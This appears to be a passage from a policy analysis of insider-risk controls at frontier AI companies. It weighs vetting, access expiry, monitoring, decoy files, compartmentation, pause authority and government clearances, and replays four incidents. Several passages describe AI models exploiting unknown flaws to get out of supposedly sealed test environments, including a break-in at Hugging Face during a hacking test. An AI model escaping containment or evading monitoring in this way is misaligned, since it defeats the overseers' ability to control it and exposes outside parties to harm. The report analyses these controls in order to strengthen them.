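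Approvers can also miss a problem that builds up over many small changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical frontier company controls its internal AI agents. In that reconstruction, reviewers judge each code change separately, and the documents don't name anyone responsible for the overall policy. Twenty individually reasonable exceptions could therefore be unreasonable in combination. A company could have one person review all current exceptions together every few months.

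Of the eight measures, checking that a test environment is sealed probably gives the most benefit for the effort. Someone who did not build the environment should check it by trying to get out, rather than by relying on documentation that it is sealed. The same principle applies to testing whether treated anthrax is really dead. However, the check has to fit the testers' tight schedules. The checker could also miss a way out, such as an unknown software flaw, that a capable model could use.

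An AI company may not know when a vendor's employee leaves. Suppose 30% of the roughly 50,000 vendor staff who give feedback on Anthropic's models leave each year, and closing an account takes a week. Almost 300 people who have left would then have working accounts at any time. Making access expire unless the vendor renews it would prevent most of this lingering access. When someone with sensitive access leaves, the company should also review their recent downloads.

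Vetting before hiring is most useful for confirming applicants' identities. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the employer's laptops running so the workers appear to be in the United States. Meeting new staff in person and checking their documents would make such fraud much harder at little cost. Deeper checks suit only the few people who could copy weights or switch off safeguards, and even these checks will miss most harmful insiders, who become harmful after joining.

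Continuous vetting is meant to catch that later change. Under the SL5 draft, everyone would be rescreened, every 18 months at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months at the highest. Companies can buy criminal-record checks, but they have no equivalent of the government's automated searches. None of the known AI insiders seems to have had an arrest or bad debt that would have exposed them, so rescreening everyone would probably produce many harmless findings and few useful ones.

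Monitoring what accounts do is more promising. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that high-risk researchers work in secured rooms without personal devices, on machines that run monitoring software. It also suggests borrowing the methods employers use to catch staff with a secret second job, such as checking network activity and badge records. Badge records are easy to falsify, and a colleague of Linwei Ding at Google did so by scanning Ding's badge for him. Alarms tied to a specific act, such as opening a decoy file, should produce fewer false positives than software that scores people's moods. OpenAI is adding such decoys to its research systems after the Hugging Face incident, and they could catch curious employees as well as models.

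*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends reporting every case in which staff disregard a security rule, whether or not they meant harm. If companies also reported how many people had access, these counts would help estimate how often insiders break controls, which is not yet known. A company that punished every reported lapse would soon get fewer reports, so it would have to learn from most of them without punishing anyone.

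Compartmentation can protect a few techniques that only a small team needs. If it applied to the whole company, it would also keep warnings from the people who need them. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what another team had seen in May, and more restrictions on sharing information between teams would have made that worse. A company that compartments its secrets therefore needs an explicit exception for safety problems, so that an engineer can report what a model did without first working out who is allowed to know that the model exists.

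Staff who spot a problem also need someone with the power to act on it. In published documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a role that can expand a model's internal use before an audit, but none that can restrict or pause that use. They acknowledge that such a person may exist inside each company. OpenAI now lets the staff it alerts end an experiment, and it is working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

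Stopping a run that turns out to be harmless wastes time but is often worthwhile. If one alarm in 500 were serious, pausing for every alarm would be justified as long as the serious incident did more harm than 500 pauses. A company can reduce the time lost by making tests easy to resume. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) reports that the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require major developers to keep controls for slowing, suspending or shutting down advanced AI. Such controls would have made little difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could presumably have stopped the test but advised against it.

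### Replaying four incidents

A Discord group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access and a guessed address. Limiting each contractor's account to the models needed for their assigned work would probably have kept the group out. Closing the accounts of people who leave probably would not have, because The Next Web and SiliconANGLE (2026) both describe the person with access as a current employee of the contractor. Requiring a second approver would not have helped, because the contractor already had permission. Vetting would have helped only if it could detect curiosity about unreleased models, which is common among people who apply to work with them. Monitoring who used the model might have ended the group's access in less than two weeks.

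The best remedy for the unauthorised edits to Grok's system prompt is an enforced second approval from someone who could refuse even a senior executive without risking their job. Allowing fewer people to edit the live prompt would have reduced the chance of someone changing it alone. There is no sign that a background check would have found anything relevant about whoever made either change.

An independent check that the network was sealed would probably have found the internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular had both overlooked. A second approver who only read the paperwork would have missed it, because the paperwork described a closed network. Clearances and background checks would not have helped, as nobody seems to have meant any harm. Stricter compartmentation could even have made the misunderstanding more likely by giving the two companies less information about each other's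 systems.

The alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June is harder to judge. The company's new rule of pausing by default for the most severe alerts would probably have stopped the run. But the staff had traced the activity to a hacking test, and a tired responder might have taken that as proof of a false alarm. A pause would also have achieved little if the tests had restarted with the same weaknesses, as they did on 7 July after the outage. Preventing the break-in at Hugging Face probably required someone with authority over the restart who also knew what the May team had seen. Checking the containment beforehand might not have been enough, because the models used previously unknown flaws.

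Vetting would probably not have prevented any of the four cases. This is partly due to which cases became public, since none involved a known spy, the kind of insider vetting is best suited to find. But even Ding, a malicious insider, had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files. An infiltrator with a false identity would test vetting much better, but no such case at a frontier AI company seems to be public.

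### Government clearances for AI staff

The main argument for government clearances is that companies can't investigate foreign intelligence links by themselves. In their agenda, Gekker and colleagues want the government to adapt its vetting for staff who handle weights, secret techniques and other sensitive material. The government could give these staff formal clearances or run only selected checks, such as one for ties to foreign intelligence services. Cleared staff could also receive classified warnings about who is targeting their company. Experts consulted for the agenda ranked this work tenth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which could profit from several of the agenda's other recommendations.

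ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, argues that an AI programme can't be secure without cleared and vetted staff, though the site would benefit from more demand for such people. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need government help to stop the most capable states, but they list the question as open and invite evidence from both sides.

Just Security warns that treating every foreign national as a presumed risk would drive researchers abroad, with China the main alternative destination. It cites a count in which 38% of people who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Losing many of them could harm the United States more than the leaks a ban would prevent, although nobody has measured either effect.

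A US export order in June 2026 showed some of the disruption that restricting model access by nationality can cause. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but a clearance rule that reserved model access for cleared citizens would shut out many of the same employees permanently.

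Clearances are a personal burden for citizens too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that vetting can involve questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and that cleared researchers may need permission to attend scientific conferences abroad. Some people with nothing to hide would rather work elsewhere than accept these conditions. Money is a smaller obstacle. At $5,000 per investigation, vetting 50 people with access to weights would cost $250,000, and vetting a company of 2,000 would cost $10 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

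Clearances could also concentrate power. A government that can withdraw a clearance can remove a researcher from a private company's most important work, and an administration in a dispute with the company could use that as leverage. The 2025 paper considers a US-led partnership in which the national security community would run personnel security for advanced AI. It acknowledges that the government might not want to share the technology or its benefits with companies or other countries. The danger depends on how the clearance system is designed. A company that receives advice about a candidate but decides for itself keeps more independence than one that must dismiss anyone the government rejects.

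Secrecy could also hide safety problems. Korbak, Wang and Balesni expect their dismissal from OpenAI to frighten former colleagues, and staff who could also lose a clearance would have more to fear. Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors who can examine confidential records and interview staff, which would let employees discuss problems without publishing secrets. If the government classified those records, the auditors would need clearances too, so the government would help decide who could inspect the company. Officials and executives would both be tempted to keep safety failures secret along with the weights, though protecting the weights doesn't require it.

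Several laws limit how companies can screen candidates. California requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate to disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Federal law also bars most private employers from screening applicants with polygraphs, though polygraphs work poorly for that purpose anyway. Employers generally can't reject people for their national origin either.

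Under export rules, by contrast, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to their country and may need a licence. American policy is to refuse licences for sharing some military information with Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, companies would probably have to exclude some employees from certain weapons-related tests, but not from models altogether.

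It proposes matching each employee's checks to their access. Most foreign employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run dangerous tests would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation. Such checks are better than a nationality ban because they consider what people do and can access. They also make sense for citizens, since Snowden and Manning were both American.

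In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the Commerce Department's order, President Trump directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The help could include personnel vetting, but the memorandum does not make clearances compulsory for private AI staff. Gekker and colleagues cite Section 1627 of the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year, on security requirements for AI that the Defense Department buys, as an example of how legislation could cover insider threats. A separate bill by Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the National Security Agency identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue guidance against theft and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*.

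Just Security suggests that the government keep sensitive findings to itself and give companies only a recommendation, or that Congress override state disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive jobs. Either would remove the obstacle Lyons described. But the right to see a report also lets candidates correct mistakes, such as being confused with someone of the same name. People refused access on secret grounds would need another way to correct them, perhaps an independent reviewer who can read the whole file and overturn the recommendation.
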